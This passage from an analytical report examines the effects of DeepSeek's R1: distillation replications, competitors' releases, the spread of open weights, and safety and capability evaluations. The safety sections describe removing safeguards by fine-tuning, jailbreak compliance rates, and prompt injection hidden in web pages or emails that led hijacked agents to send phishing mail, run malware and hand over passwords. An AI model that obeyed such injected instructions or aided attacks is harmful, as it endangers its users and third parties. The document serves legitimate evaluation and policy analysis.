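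Hugging Face's Open-R1 was the most ambitious of these projects. The company planned to copy DeepSeek's small distilled models first, then repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally take a base model through all the stages of R1's training. By 26 May 2025, Hugging Face had marked only the first step as complete. For that step it collected 350,000 of R1's solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and science, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them. This model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The two were also about level on science questions, but Hugging Face's model was 4.5 points behind on MATH-500.

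Hugging Face did not give a total cost, but one can estimate the cost of the data from an earlier set of mathematics solutions. To produce that set, it ran R1 on 512 H100 chips and got 180,000 solutions a day. At $2 per chip-hour, a day costs about $24,600 (512 × 24 × $2), or about 14 cents per solution. At that price, 350,000 solutions would cost about $48,000, and the number DeepSeek used for its small models would cost about $109,000. The true figures would be somewhat higher because some solutions are wrong.

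The last project, *s1* (2025), used the least data. Its developers fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen chatbot on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Willison, in *S1*, relayed an estimate of $6 for this run, but at $2 per chip-hour it would cost about $14. The developers also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer, which is to suppress the marker that ends its reasoning and add the word "Wait" instead. The model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, compared with R1's 79.8%.

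The 1,000 examples used to train s1 came from an experimental version of Google's closed Gemini model, although s1 is often listed among the models derived from R1. A later version, s1.1, used reasoning from R1 and also scored 56.7%. A closed model that displayed its reasoning was therefore as useful for this purpose as an open one. R1's advantages were that its licence allowed distillation and that no company could cut off access to it.

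None of the five reproduced R1. Zhang and colleagues list 15 projects that trained models with reinforcement learning similar to R1's, including TinyZero, DeepScaleR and the Hong Kong model. None of the 15 started from a model with more than 32 billion weights, while DeepSeek's base model had 671 billion. Several came from companies with plenty of chips, including ByteDance and Xiaomi, so money was not always the obstacle. Most groups probably had little reason to repeat an expensive experiment when they could download the resulting model.

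### How much the samples pass on

The replications allow a rough test of what Clark had argued, that fewer than a million samples of a model's reasoning are enough to pass its ability on to other models. The table gives results that Zhang and colleagues collected for seven models, all built from a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Most of the reasoning used to train them came from R1, though LIMO also used other models and human experts.

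| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 44.5% |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3% | not given |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 harder ones | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek's own distilled model | 800,000 | 72.6% | not given |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7% | not given |

Training on about 1,000 examples brought a model to 57% on the 2024 exam, and using 800 times as many added only about 16 points. AM used nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek but gained nothing from them. Light-R1 did as well with a tenth as many examples as DeepSeek, by using problems that other models usually got wrong. Differences of two or three points mean little here, since DeepSeek's distilled model of this size scored 69.7% instead of 72.6% when Hugging Face retested it.

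On this evidence, Clark's figure was, if anything, too high for contest mathematics. Because 817 examples cannot contain much mathematics, they probably teach a model to reason at length with what it already knows, which depends on the base model. Bespoke-Stratos scored 63.3% with a larger base model but 20.0% with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on the same data. The corresponding OpenThoughts scores were 68.0% and 31.3%. Samples are therefore an easy way to pass on reasoning to developers who already have a strong base model, and Alibaba had been releasing such models for free since before R1. This fits Mowshowitz's view that releasing the base model is the step that matters.

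Some of the copies were also less robust than the original. R1 scored five to ten points lower on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, depending on which of DeepSeek's published figures are used. Light-R1 and s1.1 lost about as much, but LIMO lost almost 13 points and OpenThoughts almost 19. Test questions in the training data may explain part of OpenThoughts' drop, since Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO described a proper effort to remove them. That explanation works less well for LIMO, whose ability may have been narrower.

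There is much less evidence outside mathematics and programming. Zhang and colleagues compared eight replication data sets with DeepSeek's, and only AM's included ordinary requests such as writing. A copy could even do better than R1 within a narrow field. Hugging Face fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on R1's solutions to programming-contest problems, and the resulting model beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. No project in the survey reproduced all of R1's abilities, including conversation and general knowledge, from samples alone.

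So Clark was right that nobody could stop other developers from building models that reason this way, and doing so turned out to cost very little. But the replications only brought smaller models closer to R1 in one or two fields, and they did not put any developer ahead of OpenAI.

Use of R1 spread further than the research projects did. American companies raced to host the model, according to Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, and most people who used it did so through these services rather than on their own machines. Mercer and colleagues mention someone who ran one of the small distilled models on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer that costs less than $100, at about one word a second.

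### OpenAI's schedule before and after R1

On 27 January 2025, while DeepSeek's app was at the top of Apple's download chart, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model". He added, "we will pull up some releases", in a post quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini. Both the Center for AI Safety and Mercer and colleagues described the release as OpenAI's response to R1.

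OpenAI had planned the timing of o3-mini's release before R1 came out. When it announced o3 in December 2024, Quartz reported that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would ship it in about "a couple of weeks", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI will launch o3 mini in a couple of weeks* (2025). Reuters' *OpenAI finalizes ‘o3 mini’ reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* also reported the news before R1 came out. OpenAI released o3-mini exactly two weeks after Altman's post. R1 may have affected the price or the publicity, but it changed the release date by a few days at most.

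OpenAI released the full o3 on 16 April, later than planned. That was nearly eleven weeks after o3-mini, which is longer than "shortly" suggests. There may have been good reasons for the delay, but OpenAI would not have taken so long if it had been rushing out its best model because of DeepSeek.

If Altman's promise referred to anything in those weeks, the best remaining candidate is Deep Research, which OpenAI launched at the start of February. OpenAI had given no public date for it, so nobody outside the company can say whether it came early. Mercer and colleagues wrote that same month that it was too soon to tell whether R1 would force OpenAI to rush its next release, as some had speculated.

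OpenAI's launch of Deep Research is also the best candidate for an example of the harm Bengio had predicted, in which a company with a close rival takes less care. OpenAI launched the tool without a system card, the document that reports a developer's safety tests. The Center for AI Safety thought this appeared to break a voluntary commitment to publish such reports "for all new significant model public releases". The omission mattered because OpenAI had just rated o3-mini a "Medium" risk for autonomy, its first model to reach that level, and Deep Research gave the public its first access to the larger o3. OpenAI published a card on 25 February, about three weeks late, when it opened the tool to more subscribers.

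Still, one late system card, for Deep Research, is weak evidence of a general decline in care. OpenAI (2025) had published a system card for o3-mini on the day of its release, only days before Deep Research and at the height of the excitement about DeepSeek. OpenAI may have regarded Deep Research as a product rather than a new model. Stronger evidence of a link between the delay and R1 would be an internal message about DeepSeek or a witness who saw OpenAI shorten its tests, but neither has become public.

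R1 gave developers an incentive to shorten safety testing before release. Interconnects argued that R1 looked so close to the frontier partly because DeepSeek released its models almost as soon as they were finished, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent time on safety tests and let government bodies examine models first. Suppose one company finishes a model in September and tests it for three months, and another finishes an equally good model in November and releases it in December. Both models reach customers at the same time, although the first company was two months ahead. The first company can restore its visible lead by testing for one month instead of three. That would be bad for safety, but it would not mean that anyone had learned to build better models sooner.

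### Whether the frontier moved sooner

A break in the trend of the best models' scores shortly after January 2025 could also be evidence of acceleration, as could a record of a leading developer taking something from R1 that it did not already have.

Progress did speed up, but too early for R1 to have been the cause. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, estimated in December 2025 that the best models had begun to improve almost twice as fast from about April 2024, nine months before R1. OpenAI's reasoning models are a more likely cause of the faster progress, and R1 was itself a product of that change. A second increase in 2025 or 2026 would be hard to attribute to R1, because companies were also spending far more on chips and using AI more heavily in their research.

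The leading American developers had little to learn from R1's central idea, because OpenAI had been selling a similar model since September 2024. Soon after R1's release, the Obsolete Newsletter quoted unnamed researchers at leading American companies. One said DeepSeek's results were "within the improvement range" they expected from ordinary progress in algorithms, and another said "I don't think anyone cares very much". These researchers may have been too proud to admit surprise, or may have missed details that colleagues found useful, but they had less reason than sales staff to reassure customers.

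On the day R1 came out, Moonshot also published the method in a report on Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Mercer and colleagues give Kimi k1.5's reported AIME score as 77.5%, about two points below R1's. If DeepSeek had kept R1 to itself, other developers would still have learned in January 2025 that the approach worked outside OpenAI, though they would have had no comparable weights to download.

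The clearest evidence that R1 sped up AI development comes from developers behind the frontier. Within 100 days of R1's release, ByteDance, Tencent and others published improved versions of its training algorithm and large sets of checked problems, many of them built on R1's outputs or its distilled models. These groups almost certainly had working reasoning models sooner than they would have without R1. Their work would speed up the frontier only if the leading developers used their findings. The leaders may have, but they rarely publish enough for anyone to check.

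The rival account is that R1 affected prices and attention but left the pace of research roughly unchanged. OpenAI cut its prices twice in the days after R1, according to Mercer and colleagues. The Obsolete Newsletter put the price of o3-mini at roughly double R1's, whereas o1 had cost 27 times as much as R1. That drop may not be entirely a response to R1, because OpenAI had presented o3-mini as a cheap model from the beginning, and at release called it the "most cost-efficient" in its reasoning series (OpenAI, 2025). Still, nobody had forecast price cuts on this scale from an open release. NTIA had expected open weights to have little effect on the industry at the frontier, which looks wrong, at least about prices.

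Investors reacted strongly but briefly. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value on 27 January, the largest one-day loss in American stock-market history, because investors thought cheap models would need fewer chips. By the time The Obsolete Newsletter wrote about the fall in February, the shares were down only 1% for the month. The cost of renting Nvidia's H100 chips had risen since DeepSeek released V3, and the big technology companies still planned to spend much more on data centres. SoftBank was reportedly negotiating to invest up to $25 billion in OpenAI at nearly twice the company's previous valuation.

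These financial effects could have sped up research or slowed it down. Cheaper models bring in more users, which justifies more data centres. But lower prices also shrink the profits that companies such as OpenAI need to pay for research, and The Obsolete Newsletter considered this the greater threat to those companies. Ball's later description of open models as "decelerationist" rests on the same point. Nobody has worked out which effect was larger, but investment did not fall after R1, so any slowing effect was weak at first.

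Overall, the evidence fits the rival account better than the claim that R1 accelerated the frontier. It does not rule out acceleration, because none of these methods would have detected it if R1 had brought the next generation of closed models forward by two or three weeks.

### More companies publish their weights

R1 had a stronger effect on whether companies released their weights than on how fast they improved their models. The clearest example is Baidu, the Chinese search company, whose chief executive had been one of the most vocal defenders of closed models in China. In June 2025 it published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), attributes such decisions partly to competitive pressure from successful open models with permissive licences. Alibaba also loosened its terms. It had restricted two of its 2024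 Qwen 2.5 models to research, but in 2025 it let anyone use, change and redistribute Qwen3.

R1 probably led other developers to make several open releases sooner, or under looser terms, than they otherwise would have. This counts against the argument that withholding weights is useless because somebody else will publish anyway, since a company that withholds its weights also reduces the pressure on competitors to release theirs.

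In America, R1 mostly gave people a patriotic reason for open release. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that there would be a global open-source standard and that "it's important that it's an American standard". He said the news about DeepSeek had "only strengthened our conviction". Interconnects considered this reason more ideological than commercial, since Meta did not need to give Llama away to improve its own products, and warned that a public company could not follow such reasons indefinitely. By July Zuckerberg was more cautious, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source.

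That same month the White House adopted the patriotic argument in its AI Action Plan. A year earlier, NTIA had advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them. The new plan aimed to encourage them, partly by making it easier for start-ups and universities to get computing power. According to the plan, open models could become the world's standard in business and research, which gave them "geostrategic value". It left each developer free to decide whether to publish. R1 made this reasoning more persuasive, but the Trump administration was hostile to AI regulation in general and might well have adopted the same policy without R1.

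OpenAI's move toward open weights is easier to connect with Chinese competition because Altman explained it. Soon after R1, he said in a public question-and-answer session that OpenAI might be "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In August 2025 the company published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman told CNBC that month that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a major reason for the decision, though not the only one. OpenAI kept its best models closed, which let it keep its lead while competing for developers who wanted open weights.

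On 4 December 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, but 22 Chinese models ranked above it. Even the original R1 from January scored higher, at 1,373 to 1,368. On a combined index of ten benchmarks, however, gpt-oss-120b scored 59, ahead of the original R1 at 48 and most of the Chinese models that ranked above it on Arena. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that companies can game such rankings.

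By then Chinese models had overtaken American ones in use, by the available measures. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models, and 63% of newly published fine-tuned models were based on Chinese models. These figures leave out copies obtained elsewhere, and a download by a business with a million customers counts the same as one by a student who deletes the file the next day.

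R1 contributed to this indirectly, since the most popular models were Alibaba's Qwen models, not DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had used Qwen for four of its six distilled models, and all the fine-tuning projects that Zhang and colleagues compared also started from Qwen. Each of the resulting models counts as a new model with a Chinese base. The rush to reproduce R1 therefore helped make Qwen the usual starting point for research, including in America. In 2024, NTIA had worried about the reverse, that China would build on American weights.

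American developers were still trying to win these users back at the end of 2026. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December and, according to The Rundown AI, promoted it as an American alternative to Chinese models. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored higher than Ergo on two other coding tests. Almost two years after R1, Amazon was presumably thinking more about Kimi than about DeepSeek. The Next Web reported in October that Mistral had published the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4, but Mistral had been releasing open models since 2023, so R1 is unlikely to have prompted the decision.

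## Safety tests of R1 and its successors, and recorded misuse

Opponents of releasing frontier models openly expected people to strip the safeguards from downloaded models and use the models to do harm. Researchers confirmed within weeks that R1's safeguards were weak. Harm is harder to establish, because the model's answers must also help an attacker, who must then act on them. Most early tests of R1 measured only how readily it answered harmful requests.

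### How readily R1 answered harmful requests

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published one of the first tests, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), on 3 February 2025. It compared the 70-billion-weight Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. The researchers gave each model a standard set of harmful requests, StrongREJECT. Another language model then graded whether each reply refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing its help was. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. After fine-tuning, they all scored above 80%.

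The closed models did no better than the open one, but their developers could still fix them. Murphy and colleagues thought that a simple filter on outputs would have protected the closed models from their attack, and they criticised the companies for not using one. DeepSeek can't add a filter to copies of its model that run on other people's computers, so the result may favour the advocates of open weights less than it seems to.

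Murphy and colleagues had not yet fine-tuned the full R1, but they tried about a dozen jailbreak prompts on it. It resisted them somewhat less well than the other models did, particularly when the requests were about non-violent crimes such as fraud and hacking. They also found a problem with the grading. One fine-tuned version of the distilled model scored over 93% for harmfulness, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the quality had dropped a lot, so a high score did not guarantee useful help.

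Cisco's security researchers tested R1 at about the same time with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. They reported that R1 blocked none of them, which All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance* describes as a 100% success rate for the attacks.

DeepSeek later ran HarmBench itself and got a less extreme result, probably because the two teams chose and graded the requests differently. The later edition of *DeepSeek-R1*, which matches the *Nature* paper, includes a safety report that scores R1 with and without the filter DeepSeek uses on its own service. The filter checks each question against a list of keywords, then uses V3 to determine whether to withdraw the answer in suspicious conversations. DeepSeek also wrote 1,120 test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, on subjects from discrimination to terrorism.

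| Model | HarmBench: safe answers | DeepSeek's questions: unsafe answers | DeepSeek's questions: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 with filter | 89.3% | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| R1 without filter | 35.0% | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| V3 without filter | 67.0% | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 9.0% | 50.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 10.7% | 3.6% |

Anyone who downloads R1 gets the version without the filter. DeepSeek attributed R1's poor HarmBench score to questions about copyright, since the model will write out song lyrics when asked. That is believable, and it shows how loosely such a score is connected with catastrophic risk. But copyright can't explain why R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers 28.9% of the time on DeepSeek's own questions about crime, which cover terrorism, drugs and hacking. The rate was 22.5% for GPT-4o and 12.3% for o1.

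R1 also did worse than V3, although DeepSeek built both on the same base model. This is partly because R1's chain of thought is visible. With the reasoning hidden, R1 scored 58.0% on HarmBench without the filter, so roughly a third of its failures appeared only in the reasoning.

DeepSeek judged R1's own safety "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's, and recommended that other companies hosting the model add a similar filter. It acknowledged that fine-tuning could undo R1's protections and that better reasoning could make dangerous plans more workable. DeepSeek collected several of the comparison scores in April 2025, three months after releasing the weights, so this comparison could not have informed the decision to release them.

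According to a former State Department official writing in Just Security, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested R1 within a week of its release, but the department did not publish the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025, comparing R1, the May 2025 update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, so an unflattering result was politically useful. Still, the finding agrees with earlier tests, including DeepSeek's own. One of the American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights,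 so the difference may be due as much to how much effort each developer put into safeguards as to whether it published the weights.

CAISI also tested agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over passwords. This mainly endangers businesses that choose DeepSeek's models, whereas the dispute over open release is mostly about people who would deliberately use a model to do harm.

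### What the models could do without safeguards

Someone who has the weights can raise both the 94% and the 8% to nearly 100%, so the difference between them hardly matters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called this the "one key flaw" of refusal tests, which examine the model as its developer released it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from FAR.AI, defines a model's safety gap as the difference between what it refuses to do and what it can do once somebody has removed its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 models, the dangerous abilities exposed by removing the safeguards grew with model size. Two models that answer every request can therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

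The distinction between willingness and ability also helps reconcile two statements by Anthropic. In February 2025 Amodei discussed DeepSeek's willingness to produce information about bioweapons on the podcast ChinaTalk. Adler (2025) reports in *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that Anthropic's leadership called DeepSeek's model the most concerning it had tested, with few if any guardrails in this area. That spring, Clark told a panel at the Hill & Valley Forum that Anthropic had run its national-security tests on DeepSeek's model and found it "significantly behind" Anthropic's own. Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'* quotes him as saying "Neither one is yet a concern for the Pentagon".

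Amodei was talking mainly about willingness and Clark about ability. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, notes that DeepSeek's model was "not yet highly capable in this domain" when Anthropic tested it. Amodei's and Clark's statements can therefore both be true, but both also suited Anthropic because they presented its competitor first as less careful and then as less capable. Outsiders can't check either statement because, as All Global News pointed out, Amodei did not specify which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or how.

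OpenAI published a much more detailed test of ability in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the result with OpenAI's closed o3 and three open models, including R1-0528.

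OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had rated o3 below that level. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

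OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed this work and agreed that even the modified model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. It also reports that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI treated both findings as reasons to publish.

The study is indirect but useful evidence about R1. R1-0528, as DeepSeek released it, was somewhat weaker in biology than models that OpenAI rated below its danger level. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, and they wrote that their comparison therefore underestimates how dangerous those models could become. The margin was also getting small, because OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product of July 2025, as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged the objection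 that Özcan and colleagues raised, that many small steps can add up to a dangerous one.

### Hacking tests of the later Chinese models

In August 2025 open models were poor at hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 solved any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints from the testers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level hacking puzzles. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when searching published code for flaws, but probably not when trying to break into a live network unnoticed.

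The Chinese models that followed R1 improved quickly. In an evaluation by CAISI (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of difficult security puzzles, level with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini but far below GPT-5.5's 71%. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests.

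In one of them, a model has to turn known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% for partial progress, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. But it never reached the final stage, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access.

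One success in ten attempts is still a concern because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. This estimate is rough because the true rate could be well above or below 10%. The simulated network also had no defenders, whereas on a real network someone might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

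Further attempts are also cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the cost of one long attempt at this network at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far than the other two, but about 70 attempts with it would cost the same as one with Opus.

Safeguards hardly interfered with these tests. UK AISI encountered only occasional refusals from V4 Pro, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* also found V4 Pro's safeguards brittle. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

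In about a year, open models therefore went from failing simulated attacks to occasionally completing one, though the two studies used different networks. There is less evidence on biology. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro tested science with exam and research questions, which do not measure help with making a weapon. UK AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results.

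### What is known about misuse

Some people have removed R1's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues cite several altered versions of R1 and its distilled models whose makers offer them to the public as "uncensored". Offering such a version is not in itself misuse. Perplexity, an American search company, made one because it wanted R1 to answer questions that Chinese censors forbid.

It is harder to find out what people then did with such models. Remler (2026) makes one of the most direct claims of harm in *Red Lines*, a risk assessment of Chinese AI from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler warns that Chinese models are already "powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". If so, people are doing serious harm with models from Chinese developers, the group that includes R1's developer, DeepSeek.

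Remler describes two ways in which these models threaten America: the Chinese state can use them, or they can spread around the world through published weights and low prices. Only the second depends on open release. Chinese government hackers could presumably get access to a Chinese company's model whether or not it published the weights. Attributing the harm from a hacking campaign to open release would therefore require knowing that the attackers could not otherwise have used the model.

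The public record of misuse is much fuller for closed models, because their developers can watch how people use them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic also found criminals who had used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It closed the accounts and, where appropriate, shared its findings with the authorities and other companies. Its monitoring was far from perfect, since one attacker used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

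Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. This is a poor measure of serious misuse because it covers every kind of rule violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Still, nobody could produce even a rough count like this for downloaded models.

A developer may not be able to tell what a user intends, even with access to the conversations. Anthropic's report includes five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could help someone make a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes the company as saying of these working scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

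If the same scientists had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would never have heard of them. Copies of open models can run on private systems "beyond monitoring", as UK AISI puts it. Most people reach R1 through hosting companies, which could inspect the traffic, but somebody planning a crime has good reason to avoid those companies. Investigators would then have to find the model on a seized computer, or work out from the attack itself that the attacker had used a particular model.

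A thin record of misuse is weak evidence that little misuse occurred if most of it would never become publicly known. Suppose, for illustration, that criminals have committed ten serious attacks with downloaded models, and that each has a 5% chance of becoming publicly known as such. The chance that the public hears of none is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with 100% if there were no attacks. By Bayes' rule, someone who began with even odds between ten attacks and none, and then heard of none, should put the probability of no attacks at about 63%. With a closed model and a 50% chance of detection per attack, the chance of hearing of none would be only about 0.1%, and the same person should put the probability of no attacks at about 99.9%.

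This argument applies to fraud and hacking, but not to the worst outcomes. Everyone would notice an epidemic or the destruction of a power grid, even if it took years to discover which model had helped. The lack of any known catastrophe of this kind is therefore stronger evidence that none has happened than the thin record of ordinary crime is that such crime is rare. It is weaker evidence about what the models could help someone do, since few people want to cause such a disaster and fewer have the means.

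The attackers in Anthropic's report also kept using Claude when they could have downloaded a free Chinese model that nobody would take away. They may have found Claude better or more convenient. But Anthropic can see only the attackers who chose Claude, so we can't tell from its report how many chose something else.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the danger depends on the user as well as the model, and the capability tests leave out the user. Before Anthropic announced the alarming hacking ability of its closed model Claude Mythos, a skilled security team had worked with the model using a great deal of computing power. Webster asks whether anyone with the skill, computing power and motive to attack China is held back only by the quality of today's open models, and answers "Maybe and maybe not". The user's skill will matter less, however,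 if models come to supply more of it. Anthropic's report already describes lone criminals running operations that would have needed several specialists a year earlier.

### A copied skill that is dangerous in itself

When R1 came out, even the best closed models were not thought to be very dangerous. This was the central point of Adler's May 2025 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Adler argued that R1 had posed little specific risk by matching o1, because o1's new skill was reasoning in general. If a closed model gained a skill directly relevant to weapons, and an open model matched it just as quickly, the result would be what Adler called a "DeepSeek for bioweapons".

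Adler was writing a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which the company called precautionary. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use biological weapons, but it had not established that the model was dangerous. The timing fits Anthropic's 2023 forecast that such help would become real within two to three years, although Anthropic made both the forecast and the assessment of Opus 4.

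Adler expected other developers to reach the same level within months, because Anthropic had no secret technique. Some would be outside American jurisdiction and publish their weights. Adler wanted the law to require testing, perhaps for a minimum period so that companies had less reason to cut corners, and also wanted an agreement with China.

Adler also considered how the argument could fail. Anthropic might have overestimated the danger of Opus 4. Few people want to kill others with a disease, and those who do might find materials harder to get than instructions. Adler did not find these possibilities very likely, or comforting enough to rely on. Anthropic had also accounted for the difficulty of getting materials by including their acquisition in its evaluations.

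Events since then have done little to test the argument. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable overall in April 2026 as GPT-5, which came out after Opus 4. If a model's ability to help with biological weapons rises with its general ability, an open model may already have reached the level that worried Anthropic, unless developers have kept the relevant knowledge out of their training data. General capability scores can't settle this, and in August 2026 Webster still treated a demonstration that a language model could help create a new pathogen as hypothetical.

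So R1 is weak evidence against the threshold camp, whose members would have allowed the release of any model they judged to be below their danger level, as the available tests suggest R1 was. Testing their approach would require a case in which a model is about to exceed the threshold, testers notice before the weights are public, and the developer agrees to withhold them. R1's release gives some reason to doubt that testers would notice in time, since CAISI had results within a week but the public didn't see them until September. Remler wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. That would warn defenders sooner, but it couldn't stop anyone from downloading weights that were already public.

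Remler also argues that governments should measure what a model can do in absolute terms, not how far it trails the American leaders. A model that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous even if a better one exists. The threshold camp needs such a measure to decide which models are too dangerous to release, but governments were far from agreeing on one when Kimi K3 was assessed. On 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model could attack weakly defended networks on its own and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. TechInformed reported that Moonshot went ahead with the release.

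## The delay between closed and open models from 2025 to 2026

R1 came out about five weeks after the December version of OpenAI's o1. If open-weight models had stayed that close, withholding weights would have gained American companies very little time, and defenders would have had almost no warning of what attackers could soon download. Most later estimates put open models three to eight months behind closed ones, although the gap has briefly been much smaller.

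### Months behind and points behind

The delay is the time between a closed model reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The score gap is the difference in score between the best closed and open models on a single date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the delay as *D − T*, where *D* is an open model's release date and *T* is the date a closed model first scored at least as high.

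The delay in time and the gap in score can give very different impressions of the same model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the delay was 103 days, or 3.4 months. But by June Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, nine points higher than GLM-5.2.

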